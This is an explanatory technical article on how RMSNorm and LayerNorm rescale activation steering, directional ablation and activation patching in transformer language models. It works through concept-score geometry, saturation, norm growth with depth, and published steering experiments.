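# How normalization layers rescale activation steering and patching

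## Residual streams, normalization layers, steering and patching

Activation steering and activation patching intervene on a transformer language model while it runs, without changing its weights. The model represents each token of its input (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector, and it updates these vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. In steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse more requests or flatter its user less. In patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and observes how the prediction changes, which helps to locate the part of the network responsible for that prediction.

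Steering and patching usually change an activation's norm (its Euclidean length) as well as its direction. Most current language models contain normalization layers, which divide an activation by a measure of its size before the next stage of computation uses it. The effect of an edit therefore depends on how these layers rescale the edited activation.

### The residual stream

The standard description of the transformer for this kind of work comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first looks up an embedding vector for each token. It then runs a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or small feed-forward network). Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector at a position.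 Each computes a new vector of the same size, its write, and adds it to what is already there. The running total is the residual stream. After $\ell$ layers it equals the embedding plus all attention writes $a^{(k)}$ and MLP writes $m^{(k)}$ so far:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

The outputs of the heads in an attention block also add up, so each head contributes its own term to the sum. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene, because a researcher can remove, replace, or add a term. The stream's vectors have hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

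Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their account because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This simplification is reasonable for studying the weights of an unedited model, but it is less safe for interventions, because the scaling depends on the contents of the stream, which an intervention changes.

### Where the normalization layers sit

In a pre-norm transformer, the most common design, a normalization layer stands in front of each block. With $N$ for a normalization layer, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give one layer of such a model in a form equivalent to this:

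$$h_{\text{mid}} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\left(N_1(h^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}\left(N_2(h_{\text{mid}})\right)$$

The attention block receives a normalized copy of the stream and adds its write to the original, which stays unnormalized. The MLP block then does the same with the updated stream. After the last of $L$ layers, one more normalization layer acts on the stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the result into logits, the scores from which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

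$$y = W_U\, N_{\text{final}}\left(h^{(L)}\right)$$

A pre-norm model with 32 layers thus normalizes each token's stream at 65 points: two in every layer and one at the end.

The original transformer of 2017 used a different order, now known as post-norm. It added the write to the stream and then normalized the sum, so the stream left every block with a standard size. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* why developers moved away from it. At the start of training, post-norm models have large gradients near the output and need a warm-up phase with a very small learning rate. In a German–English translation experiment, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimizer reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up.

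In a post-norm model, an edit to the residual stream keeps its original size only until the next normalization layer. In a pre-norm model, the added vector stays in the stream until the final normalization, and each block before then reads a differently scaled copy of it. Pre-norm also leaves the stream's norm unconstrained, and it typically grows with depth, as *GeoNorm* (2026) notes.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

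Two normalization layers are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm. For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates, its present-day form is:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \mu)^2$$

The module subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates from each coordinate, then divides the result by the normalization scale, which here is the standard deviation of the coordinates. Finally, it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain $g_i$ and adds a learned shift $b_i$. The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

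RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, omits the mean subtraction and the shift:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

RMSNorm divides an activation vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Zhang and Sennrich argued that LayerNorm's benefit came from its division step rather than from subtracting the mean. In their experiments on several tasks, RMSNorm matched LayerNorm's quality closely and shortened running times by 7% to 64%.

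With every gain set to 1 and the shift and epsilon ignored, RMSNorm divides the activation $(4, 2, 0, 2)$ by its root mean square, about 2.45, and returns roughly $(1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82)$. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 2, divides by the standard deviation, about 1.41, and returns $(1.41, 0, -1.41, 0)$. Doubling the activation to $(8, 4, 0, 4)$ changes neither output, because each divisor doubles too. Adding 10 to every coordinate doesn't change the LayerNorm output, but RMSNorm now returns about $(1.16, 0.99, 0.83, 0.99)$. A steering vector with equal values in all coordinates would therefore have no effect on any block that reads through LayerNorm, but it could have a large effect under RMSNorm.

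The proofs in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a paper on image generation, use a form of the same definitions that makes the geometry plainer. Without gain, shift and epsilon,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the norm. LayerNorm has the same form once the mean is gone. Every activation, long or short, ends up on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and only its direction survives. In a model with 4,096 coordinates that radius is 64. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, but training fixes the gain once and for all, so it is the same for every input. The normalization scale is different for every activation.

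The scale depends only on the activation being normalized. Batch normalization, the earlier method, took its statistics from a batch of training examples, whereas Ba and colleagues computed them separately for each example. In a transformer, each normalization layer therefore computes a separate scale for each token position. An edit at one position changes the scale there and affects other positions only through attention.

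Neither of the two original formulas includes the constant $\epsilon$. Software adds it to prevent division by a number close to zero. The documentation of PyTorch's *RMSNorm* places it inside the square root, as above, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a value of about $10^{-5}$ for LayerNorm. With epsilon, doubling an activation does change the normalized output, but only slightly unless the activation is tiny. For an activation with a root mean square of 1, an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ raises the scale by about five parts in a million.

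### What current open models use

Most open models use RMSNorm in the pre-norm position. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey updated to April 2026, Raschka finds that Llama, Gemma and most others have switched from LayerNorm to RMSNorm, and that most models since GPT have placed their normalization layers before the blocks. Some of the exceptions are models that interpretability researchers often use. The table gives the attention step for each arrangement; the MLP step has the same form.

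| Arrangement | Attention step | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $h \leftarrow N(h + \text{Attn}(h))$ | Original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | $h \leftarrow h + \text{Attn}(N(h))$ | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 1 |
| Before and after the block | $h \leftarrow h + N_2(\text{Attn}(N_1(h)))$ | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 |
| After the block only | $h \leftarrow h + N(\text{Attn}(h))$ | OLMo 2 |

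*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) classes Google's Gemma 1 as pre-norm only and later Gemma generations as having normalization on both sides of each block. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) confirms this for the newest generation. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the attention step for Gemma 2, in which the second normalization layer rescales the block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. The size of what the block adds to the stream therefore depends on the learned gain and the direction of the output, not on the output's size. Doubling an attention block's raw output would not change what is added. Researchers who edit a block's output in these models should specify whether they do so before or after the second normalization layer.

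OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, departs further from the pre-norm design. Its blocks read the residual stream without normalizing it and normalize only their outputs, so results about pre-norm models can't be assumed to hold for it.

### Steering by addition

The simplest way to steer is to add a vector to the stream at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is a steering vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Steering assumes that models represent many high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving an activation along a refusal direction, for example, makes refusal more likely. The coefficient must be large enough to have a visible effect but small enough not to degrade the text.

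Turner and colleagues introduced this technique in 2023 as Activation Addition, computing the steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) extended it by averaging the differences over a set of hand-written prompts, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues recount. Turner's group also measured how the coefficient affects the probabilities of individual next tokens, and Rimsky's group measured how it affects the probability of the target behaviour.

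Averaging in this way is known as difference of means. A researcher collects a set $P$ of texts that show the concept and a set $Q$ that do not, records the activation $h_j$ for each text at the same layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j \in Q} h_j, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Methods for extracting a steering vector vary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 500 responses that express a concept such as "evil" or "joy" and 500 that do not, and averaged the residual stream over all tokens of each response. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) extracted a refusal direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, using only the activation at the last token of each instruction, recorded after the normalization layer. Recording after normalization affects the vector because activations with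 larger norms count for more in a raw average, whereas normalization gives each text roughly the same weight.

Coefficients from different papers are not directly comparable. Some researchers scale the steering vector to length 1, as in the formula above. Others add $\alpha v$ with the vector at its original length, so a coefficient of 2 and a vector of length 10 move the activation by 20. Researchers also add the vector at different positions, either at every position of the prompt or only at the last token.

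### Directional ablation

Instead of adding a direction, a researcher can remove it. Directional ablation computes how far the activation extends along $\hat{v}$ and subtracts exactly that amount:

$$h' = h - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top}h$$

Ablation removes the activation's component along the steering direction and leaves the rest unchanged. This is convenient in practice because there is no coefficient to choose, but Vu and Nguyen point out that the method can only remove a feature completely, not weaken it. Ablation also shortens the activation, unless the component was already zero. Later blocks can write the direction back into the stream, so ablating it at one layer does not guarantee that it stays absent.

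### Activation patching

Patching serves explanation more than control. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, for example "The capital of France is" (the clean prompt) and "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted prompt). The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations. Then the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt and, at one layer $\ell$ and one token position $i$, overwrites the activation with the stored one:

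$$h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{corrupted}) \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{clean})$$

The rest of the computation then continues from the patched activation. The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this difference moves most of the way back to its value in the clean run, the activation at that site carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the procedure across layers and positions shows where the model carries this information. Researchers also do the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run.

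Often the aim is to test one component, such as a single attention head. In that case the researcher exchanges only its write $w$ and keeps the rest of the stream:

$$h' = h_{\text{corrupted}} - w_{\text{corrupted}} + w_{\text{clean}}$$

Patching the whole residual stream activation copies the clean run's norm along with its contents. Patching only one component's output produces a mixture of the two runs that occurred in neither, and its norm may differ from both.

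### Editing before normalization, reading after it

Researchers usually steer and patch the unnormalized residual stream. In a pre-norm model, every later block receives the stream after a normalization layer has divided it by a scale that the edit may have changed.

Some work, such as Vu and Nguyen's, avoids the first division by editing the normalized copy, but the raw stream is the most common site for steering according to Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The stream is a sum of writes, but a vector added to it changes the input to every later block. Those blocks may then write something different, so the final activation is not the old one plus the added vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* attributes this to the non-linear MLPs, the normalization layers, and attention, which draws on other positions. The normalization scale is the easiest of these to isolate, because it is a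 single number per token at each normalization layer, and a researcher can record it with and without the edit.

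## What a normalization layer does to an added vector

The effect of an added steering vector on the next block's input depends on the norms of the activation and the vector, and on the angle between them. This follows algebraically from the definition of RMSNorm, so it holds for every pre-norm model that uses RMSNorm, regardless of training.

### Scale invariance

Epsilon aside, doubling an activation does not change its RMSNorm output, and the same holds for any positive factor $k$. Because $\text{RMS}(kx) = k\,\text{RMS}(x)$, as Zhang and Sennrich note,

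$$\text{RMSNorm}(kx) = g \odot \frac{kx}{k\,\text{RMS}(x)} = \text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

With a negative factor the size still cancels but the sign remains, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same root mean square.

An edit can affect the next block only by changing the activation's direction, so the quantity to calculate is the angle between the original and edited activations. If a researcher adds a vector and then rescales the sum to the activation's original norm, the next block receives the same input as it would have without the rescaling.

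### The concept score after an addition

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe an activation by two numbers. One is its norm $r$. The other is its concept score $c$, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering direction $\hat{v}$. A score of 1 means that the activation points exactly along the steering direction, 0 means that it is perpendicular to it, and −1 means that it points the opposite way. With $u$ for a vector of length 1 that holds the direction of all the remaining content, the activation is

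$$h = rc\,\hat{v} + r\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$$

Adding $\alpha\hat{v}$ changes only the first term:

$$h' = (rc + \alpha)\,\hat{v} + r\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$$

The two terms are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the new norm:

$$\lVert h' \rVert^2 = (rc+\alpha)^2 + r^2(1-c^2) = r^2 + 2\alpha rc + \alpha^2$$

The new concept score is the part along $\hat{v}$ divided by this norm:

$$c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{\sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha rc + \alpha^2}}$$

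For an activation of norm 100 perpendicular to the steering direction ($r = 100$, $c = 0$), the formula gives the following values. The last column, $r / \lVert h' \rVert$, is the size of the activation's original content in the normalized copy after the edit, divided by its size there before the edit.

| Steering coefficient | Norm after the edit | Angle turned | Concept score | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
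| 50 | 111.8 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 141.4 | 45.0° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 223.6 | 63.4° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1000 | 1005.0 | 84.3° | 0.995 | 0.10 |

If we divide the numerator and denominator by $r$, the formula depends only on the starting score and the ratio $\alpha / r$, the relative strength. A coefficient of 50 on an activation of norm 100 has the same effect on the next block as a coefficient of 500 on an activation of norm 1,000. Norms differ between layers and tokens, so the relative strength of a single coefficient varies too.

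The change in score also depends on the starting score. If the activation has a norm of 100 and the coefficient is 50, a starting score of 0.3 rises by 0.34 to 0.64, while a starting score of −0.3 rises by 0.51 to 0.21.

### Saturation and attenuation

The table contains two separate effects. One is that the push along the steering direction saturates. From a start at zero, the first 100 units of coefficient raise the concept score by 0.71, the next 100 by 0.19, and the following 800 by only 0.10. Differentiating the formula gives the gain per unit:

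$$\frac{dc'}{d\alpha} = \frac{r^2(1-c^2)}{\lVert h' \rVert^3}$$

In the worked example, the score rises per unit of coefficient by 0.01 at a coefficient of 0, 0.0035 at 100, and about 0.00001 at 1,000. No coefficient can raise the score above 1, so with every gain set to 1, the steering direction can contribute at most $\sqrt{d}$ to the normalized activation.

The normalization layer also shrinks all other content, and can shrink it almost to nothing. Suppose an MLP neuron's input weights are perpendicular to the steering direction, and its weighted sum over the normalized activation is 2.0 before the edit. With a coefficient of 200, that sum falls by more than half, to 0.89, even though the neuron has no connection to the steered concept.

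Attention scores can lose more of the original content than this, because each score is the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another. If both positions have a norm of 100 and the researcher steers both with a coefficient of 200, the original content in the query and the key shrinks to 0.45 of its size. The part of the score that comes only from the original content then falls to $0.45 \times 0.45$, or 0.20, of its previous value. Some recent models normalize queries and keys a second time, and this calculation does not apply to them.

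A change in behaviour under strong steering can therefore occur because the model is responding to the concept or because it is missing information it normally uses. If the concept score starts at zero and the relative strength is small, the score rises in proportion to the strength, while the loss of other content is proportional to the square of the strength. A relative strength of 0.1 produces a score of 0.10 and leaves other content at 0.995 of its original size. At 0.2, the figures are 0.20 and 0.98. At a relative strength of 2, the other content shrinks to less than half its original size.

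Adding a steering vector can also shorten an activation if the activation points away from the steering direction and the coefficient is small. For example, if an activation has a norm of 100 and a cosine similarity of −0.3 with the steering direction, adding 30 units along that direction exactly cancels the opposing component. The norm falls to 95.4, so after normalization the rest of the activation is about 5% larger than it would be without steering.

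### Small edits and the Jacobian

The concept-score formula covers an addition along one chosen direction. For small edits in any direction, the corresponding tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output. Take the map that divides a vector by its length, and write $\hat{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert$. A small edit $\delta$ changes the vector by $\delta$ and its length by $\hat{x}^{\top}\delta$, the part of the edit that lies along the vector. Keeping only terms of first order gives

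$$\frac{x + \delta}{\lVert x + \delta \rVert} \approx \hat{x} + \frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(\delta - \hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}\delta\right)$$

so the Jacobian of this map is

$$J = \frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. RMSNorm multiplies the result by $\sqrt{d}$ and then by the learned gain, which *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes as a diagonal matrix. The full expression is

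$$J_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x \rVert}\,\text{diag}(g)\left(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}\right)$$

The bracket is a projection that removes the part of the edit parallel to the activation and keeps the perpendicular part. The fraction in front weakens every edit in proportion to the activation's norm. *Chaos in reason* (2026) concludes that if an earlier operation has enlarged the activation, the next normalization layer shrinks any perturbation by the same factor.

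*Transforming Rank* (2026) separates the projection from the division with a modified RMSNorm that divides by the same scale but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. The modified version's output is the same as RMSNorm's, but its Jacobian contains only the division. The projection therefore arises only because an edit changes the normalization scale. An edit along the activation raises the activation and its divisor in the same proportion, so the two changes cancel.

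Adding a vector of length 1 perpendicular to an activation of norm 100 rotates the activation by 0.57 degrees. If the activation has norm 200, the same vector rotates it by 0.29 degrees. Adding a vector parallel to the activation only rescales it, and the normalization layer cancels the rescaling exactly, so the edit has no effect on the next block. This is true for a parallel vector of any length, unless it reverses the activation or reduces it to zero.

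Part of a steering vector is wasted in this way whenever the vector overlaps with the activation. At a concept score of 0.6, the component perpendicular to the activation, which can turn it, has 80% of the vector's length. The initial gain in concept score per unit of coefficient is only 64% of what it would be for an activation perpendicular to the vector, because only part of that turning moves the activation towards $\hat{v}$.

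The Jacobian is accurate only for small edits. In the example with norm 100 and a starting score of zero, linear extrapolation from it gives a concept score of 0.5 for a coefficient of 50, 1.0 for 100 and 2.0 for 200. The true scores are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89, and the score is a cosine, so it cannot exceed 1. Jacobian estimates are therefore usable at a relative strength of 0.1 or 0.2 but overstate the effect of strong steering.

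### LayerNorm removes one more direction

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is itself a projection: it removes the part of the activation that lies along the vector $\mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. In symbols, without gain, shift and epsilon,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Px}{\lVert Px \rVert}, \qquad P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

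The concept-score formula still holds if we first apply $P$ to the activation and the steering vector. The norm $r$ becomes the norm of the centred activation, the coefficient $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha\lVert P\hat{v} \rVert$, and the concept score becomes the cosine between the two centred vectors. If a unit steering vector has a component of 0.6 along $\mathbf{1}$, centring reduces its length to 0.8, so a coefficient of 100 acts like one of 80.

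Such large overlaps are unlikely to arise by chance. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction has a typical overlap of 1/64 with $\mathbf{1}$, and removing the component along $\mathbf{1}$ shortens the vector by about one part in 8,000. Steering vectors are not random, however, so a researcher using a LayerNorm model can check the mean of the vector's coordinates before choosing a coefficient. Under LayerNorm, small edits along $\mathbf{1}$ or along the centred activation itself have no effect on the next block.

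### The role of the gain

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that an RMSNorm output stays on the ellipsoid defined by the learned gain, whatever vector is added. Saturation therefore persists with any gain. According to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024), LayerNorm's mean subtraction confines the normalized vectors to a plane, which the gain also tilts.

The gain changes the strength of the steering vector relative to the rest of the activation. Suppose a unit steering vector is added with a coefficient of 100 to an activation with a norm of 100. The steering vector lies in coordinates with a gain of 0.5, and the original activation lies in coordinates with a gain of 1. After the division, the two parts are equally long, at 0.71 of the total each. After the gain, the steering part is half as long as the rest. Each normalization layer has its own gain,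 so the attention and MLP blocks of the same layer can receive the same steering vector at different strengths.

The gain doesn't affect the normalization scale, because the layer multiplies by the gain after dividing by the scale. A researcher can therefore merge the gain into the next weight matrix and use the formulas above unchanged. The concept score then describes the activation before the gain is applied, and the merged weights determine how strongly the block responds to it.

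### What does not cancel

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the magnitude of the residual stream as "close to free in the forward direction", because each block depends far more on the stream's direction. This is true of the block's input but not of the sum that follows, because the model adds the block's output to the stream at its full magnitude.

The effect of this follows from the architecture and needs no measurement. Suppose that a block produces a write $w$ that is perpendicular to the stream. The write turns the stream by the angle

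$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 98 to a stream of norm 100 raises the norm to 140. A later perpendicular write of length 30 then turns the stream by 12.1 degrees instead of 16.7, because the angle is the arctangent of the write's length divided by the stream's norm. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same formula for an architecture that rescales the stream to a fixed norm after each perpendicular write. In an ordinary pre-norm model, the next normalization layer does this rescaling on the copy that the following block reads.

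Changing only the length of the stream has no effect on the next block, but it affects every block after that. Suppose a researcher multiplies a stream of norm 100 by 1.4. The next block receives the same normalized input as before, so it writes the same vector of length 30. That vector turns the longer stream by 12.1 degrees instead of 16.7, so the following block receives an input that differs from the unedited one by 4.6 degrees.

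The difference accumulates over the layers. Ten writes of length 30, all perpendicular to the stream and to one another, turn a stream of norm 100 by 43 degrees and a stream of norm 140 by 34 degrees. A large steering vector lengthens the stream, so both the vector and whatever else was in the stream at the time of the edit become harder for later blocks to change. What those blocks add has less influence.

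Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain why the blocks cannot compensate for a longer stream. The normalization layer removes the stream's length from a block's input, so the block cannot scale its write to match. Training can fit the size of the writes only to the average norm over tokens, which makes them too small for tokens with an unusually long stream and too large for tokens with a short one. Strong steering makes the stream unusually long, with norms that may not have occurred in training.

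This resistance exists in unedited models too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that at the start of training all blocks produce writes of the same expected norm, while the stream grows with depth, so later writes change its direction less. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes the same effect and reports a small training experiment in which placing an RMSNorm directly after the embedding raised the stream's initial magnitude from about 2 to about 45 and increased perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.4. This suggests that the stream's length matters even in a pre-norm model. The experiment is weak evidence about steering, since the added RMSNorm also alters the gradients during training, and steering acts on a finished model.

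Figliolia and Millidge designed an architecture in which each write to the residual stream rotates it by a controlled angle, whatever the stream's norm. Their models reached a lower training loss than standard transformers, and the advantage grew with depth. This evidence also comes from training new models rather than editing existing ones, but it suggests that performance suffers in practice when a large stream norm reduces the influence of each write.

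The angles above are calculated with the write held fixed, but an added steering vector also changes what later blocks write. The calculation therefore shows only the effect of length and does not predict the final activation.

Post-norm models do not build up this resistance, because each normalization layer resets the length of the residual stream. Gemma 2 and its successors still build it up, because their extra normalization of each block's output does not depend on the stream's length. In OLMo 2, the blocks take the unnormalized stream as input, so a change in its length affects even the first block after the edit.

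### Very large coefficients

An early experiment with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) showed the combined effect of saturation and resistance. The experimenter added a very large vector to the residual stream at layer 20 and tracked the norms and predictions through the remaining layers. At the edited positions, what later layers added was tiny compared with the stream. The predictions there, read out after each layer with a trained probe, had already settled at layer 20 and hardly changed afterwards.

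The text that followed could still be reasonable. Attention moves information between positions only from the normalized copy of the stream, where the injected vector has a limited size at any coefficient. If later positions attend only weakly to the edited ones, they continue almost normally. Raising the coefficient from 1,000 to 10,000 makes almost no difference to later positions, because the normalized copy of the edited stream has already stopped changing.

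Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in their paper for the ICML 2026 conference, proved what happens when a researcher steers every position. Their Proposition 4.1 applies to pre-norm transformers with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. If the researcher adds $\alpha v$ at some layer $\ell$ and lets $\alpha$ grow without limit, the logits at each position approach

$$y(\alpha) \to W_U\,N_{\text{final}}(v)$$

For a coefficient that grows in the negative direction, the limit is the same expression with $-v$ in place of $v$. The proof begins by writing out the stream just before the final normalization:

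$$h^{(L)}(\alpha) = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

Here $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the blocks after the steered layer add to the stream. It depends on $\alpha$ in a complicated way because each of those blocks takes its input from the edited stream. But that input is normalized, so it lies on a fixed surface for every value of $\alpha$, which limits the size of the block's output. $R(\alpha)$ is therefore bounded, and the original activation $h^{(\ell)}$ does not depend on $\alpha$. Only $\alpha v$ keeps growing as $\alpha$ increases, so the other two terms approach zero after the final normalization layer divides by the norm.

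The steering vector must not be zero at any position, and with LayerNorm it must not be zero after mean subtraction either.

All of the model's information about the prompt is in $h^{(\ell)}$ and $R(\alpha)$. In the limit, both drop out, and the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the token that actually comes next. Once the prediction no longer depends on the coefficient or the prompt, stronger steering can't make the cross-entropy any worse, so it plateaus.

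The proposition describes only a limit. How large the coefficient must be for a given model to come close to it depends on both the activation at the steered layer and the later writes. In the worked example, a coefficient of 1,000 gives a concept score of 0.995 at the next block. If the later writes add up to a vector of length 500, perpendicular to both the steering vector and the original activation, the score falls to 0.89 at the final normalization because those writes still make up a substantial part of the stream.

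### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models: a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters that they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including "joy", "evil", "medical" and "sycophancy", and measured the cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In all models, the cross-entropy was lowest near a coefficient of zero, rose on both sides, and levelled off at large positive and negative coefficients. The plateau that the proposition predicts therefore appears in real models at coefficients that experiments can reach.

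The tokens that dominated at a coefficient of 200 are also consistent with the limit. For "joy" they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and for "medical" they included "cardiovascular" and "patients". These coefficients multiply steering vectors at their original length. In a separate run with vectors scaled to length 1, the researchers used a coefficient of 2,000 to identify the dominant tokens.

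Steering early layers produced dominant tokens that were less often related to the concept. The formula for the limit may explain this, because it applies the unembedding matrix directly to the steering vector and leaves out the effect of the later layers. A direction that represents a concept in an early layer may not point towards words for that concept at the output.

### The simplified model behind the other theorems

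The paper's remaining theorems concern a much simpler model, so they do not automatically carry over to transformers. This model stores one freely adjustable vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain the logits. It has no attention, later layers or normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that it reproduces the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and that each concept corresponds to its own separate set of tokens.

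Three results follow from these assumptions. First, as the coefficient increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those within it. Second, the average probability of the target concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve. Third, for small coefficients, cross-entropy rises with the square of the coefficient, so even weak steering reduces overall accuracy somewhat.

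In the simplified model, the logits grow in proportion to the coefficient, without limit. At large coefficients, the probability of every token except the few that the steering vector favours most approaches zero, so the cross-entropy would keep rising. In a transformer, the final normalization keeps the logits bounded, so several tokens can keep some probability however strong the steering is, and the cross-entropy plateaus.

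Steering the middle and late layers of the eleven transformers consistently produced the rise and fall in individual token probabilities. The S-shaped curve for the concept appeared less consistently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues estimated this curve by asking another language model, Gemma 3 12B, whether each steered text expressed the concept. Most curves had the predicted shape, but steering early layers gave erratic results, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens over a range of coefficients, and the text degenerated.

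Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. For "evil" in Gemma 3 1B, the researchers traced the early rise to the judge, which had accepted texts containing words only loosely related to evil, such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise.

In the simplified model, the response to a growing steering coefficient follows an S-shaped curve, which flattens because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In a transformer, saturation at the normalization layers also flattens the curve. The experiments did not separate these two causes, so an S-shaped curve in a transformer does not confirm the simplified model's mechanism.

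## Why one steering strength acts differently across layers and tokens

The effect of an added steering vector on the next block depends on the vector's strength relative to the residual stream. The stream's norm varies across layers, models, and the tokens of a single prompt, so the same coefficient steers most strongly where that norm is smallest.

### Norm growth with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. This figure, from 2023, is an average over dozens of prompts. It leaves out the first token of each prompt, whose norm follows a different curve. At that rate, the norm $n$ layers further on is

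$$\lVert h^{(\ell+n)} \rVert \approx 1.045^{\,n}\,\lVert h^{(\ell)} \rVert$$

The activation norm grows by a factor of 5.8 over 40 layers, so the relative strength of a fixed coefficient falls by the same factor. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation. When the activation has norm 100, a coefficient of 50 has a relative strength of 0.5 and turns the activation by 26.6 degrees. Forty layers later the norm is about 582, so the same coefficient has a relative strength of 0.086 and turns the activation by 4.9 degrees.

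The norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers in many other models, but not in all of them. It grows faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2, and it falls at some layers in some EleutherAI models.

One proposed explanation is that a block can overshadow old content more easily than cancel it. To cancel a feature, a block must write its exact opposite. But the block reads only a normalized copy of the stream, in which a feature of length 10 in a stream of norm 100 looks the same as one of length 20 in a stream of norm 200. The block writes the same vector in both cases, so it cannot cancel both features. To overshadow older content, each layer only has to write slightly longer vectors than the one before, which shrinks the older content as a share of the total.

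The weights of GPT-2 XL support part of this account. The matrices that produce the attention writes grow with depth at about the same rate as the writes. From layer 30 to layer 43, the MLP blocks also produce increasingly large outputs for random inputs of a standard size. The growth therefore comes at least partly from the weights, but this doesn't show why training produced it.

### How fast the stream should grow

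*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a calculation that explains why the norm of the residual stream should grow somewhat with depth. If $L$ layers write independent vectors of length 1, the expected squared norm of their sum is $L$, so the norm grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. Another layer would need to write a vector of about that length to have a comparable influence on the stream.

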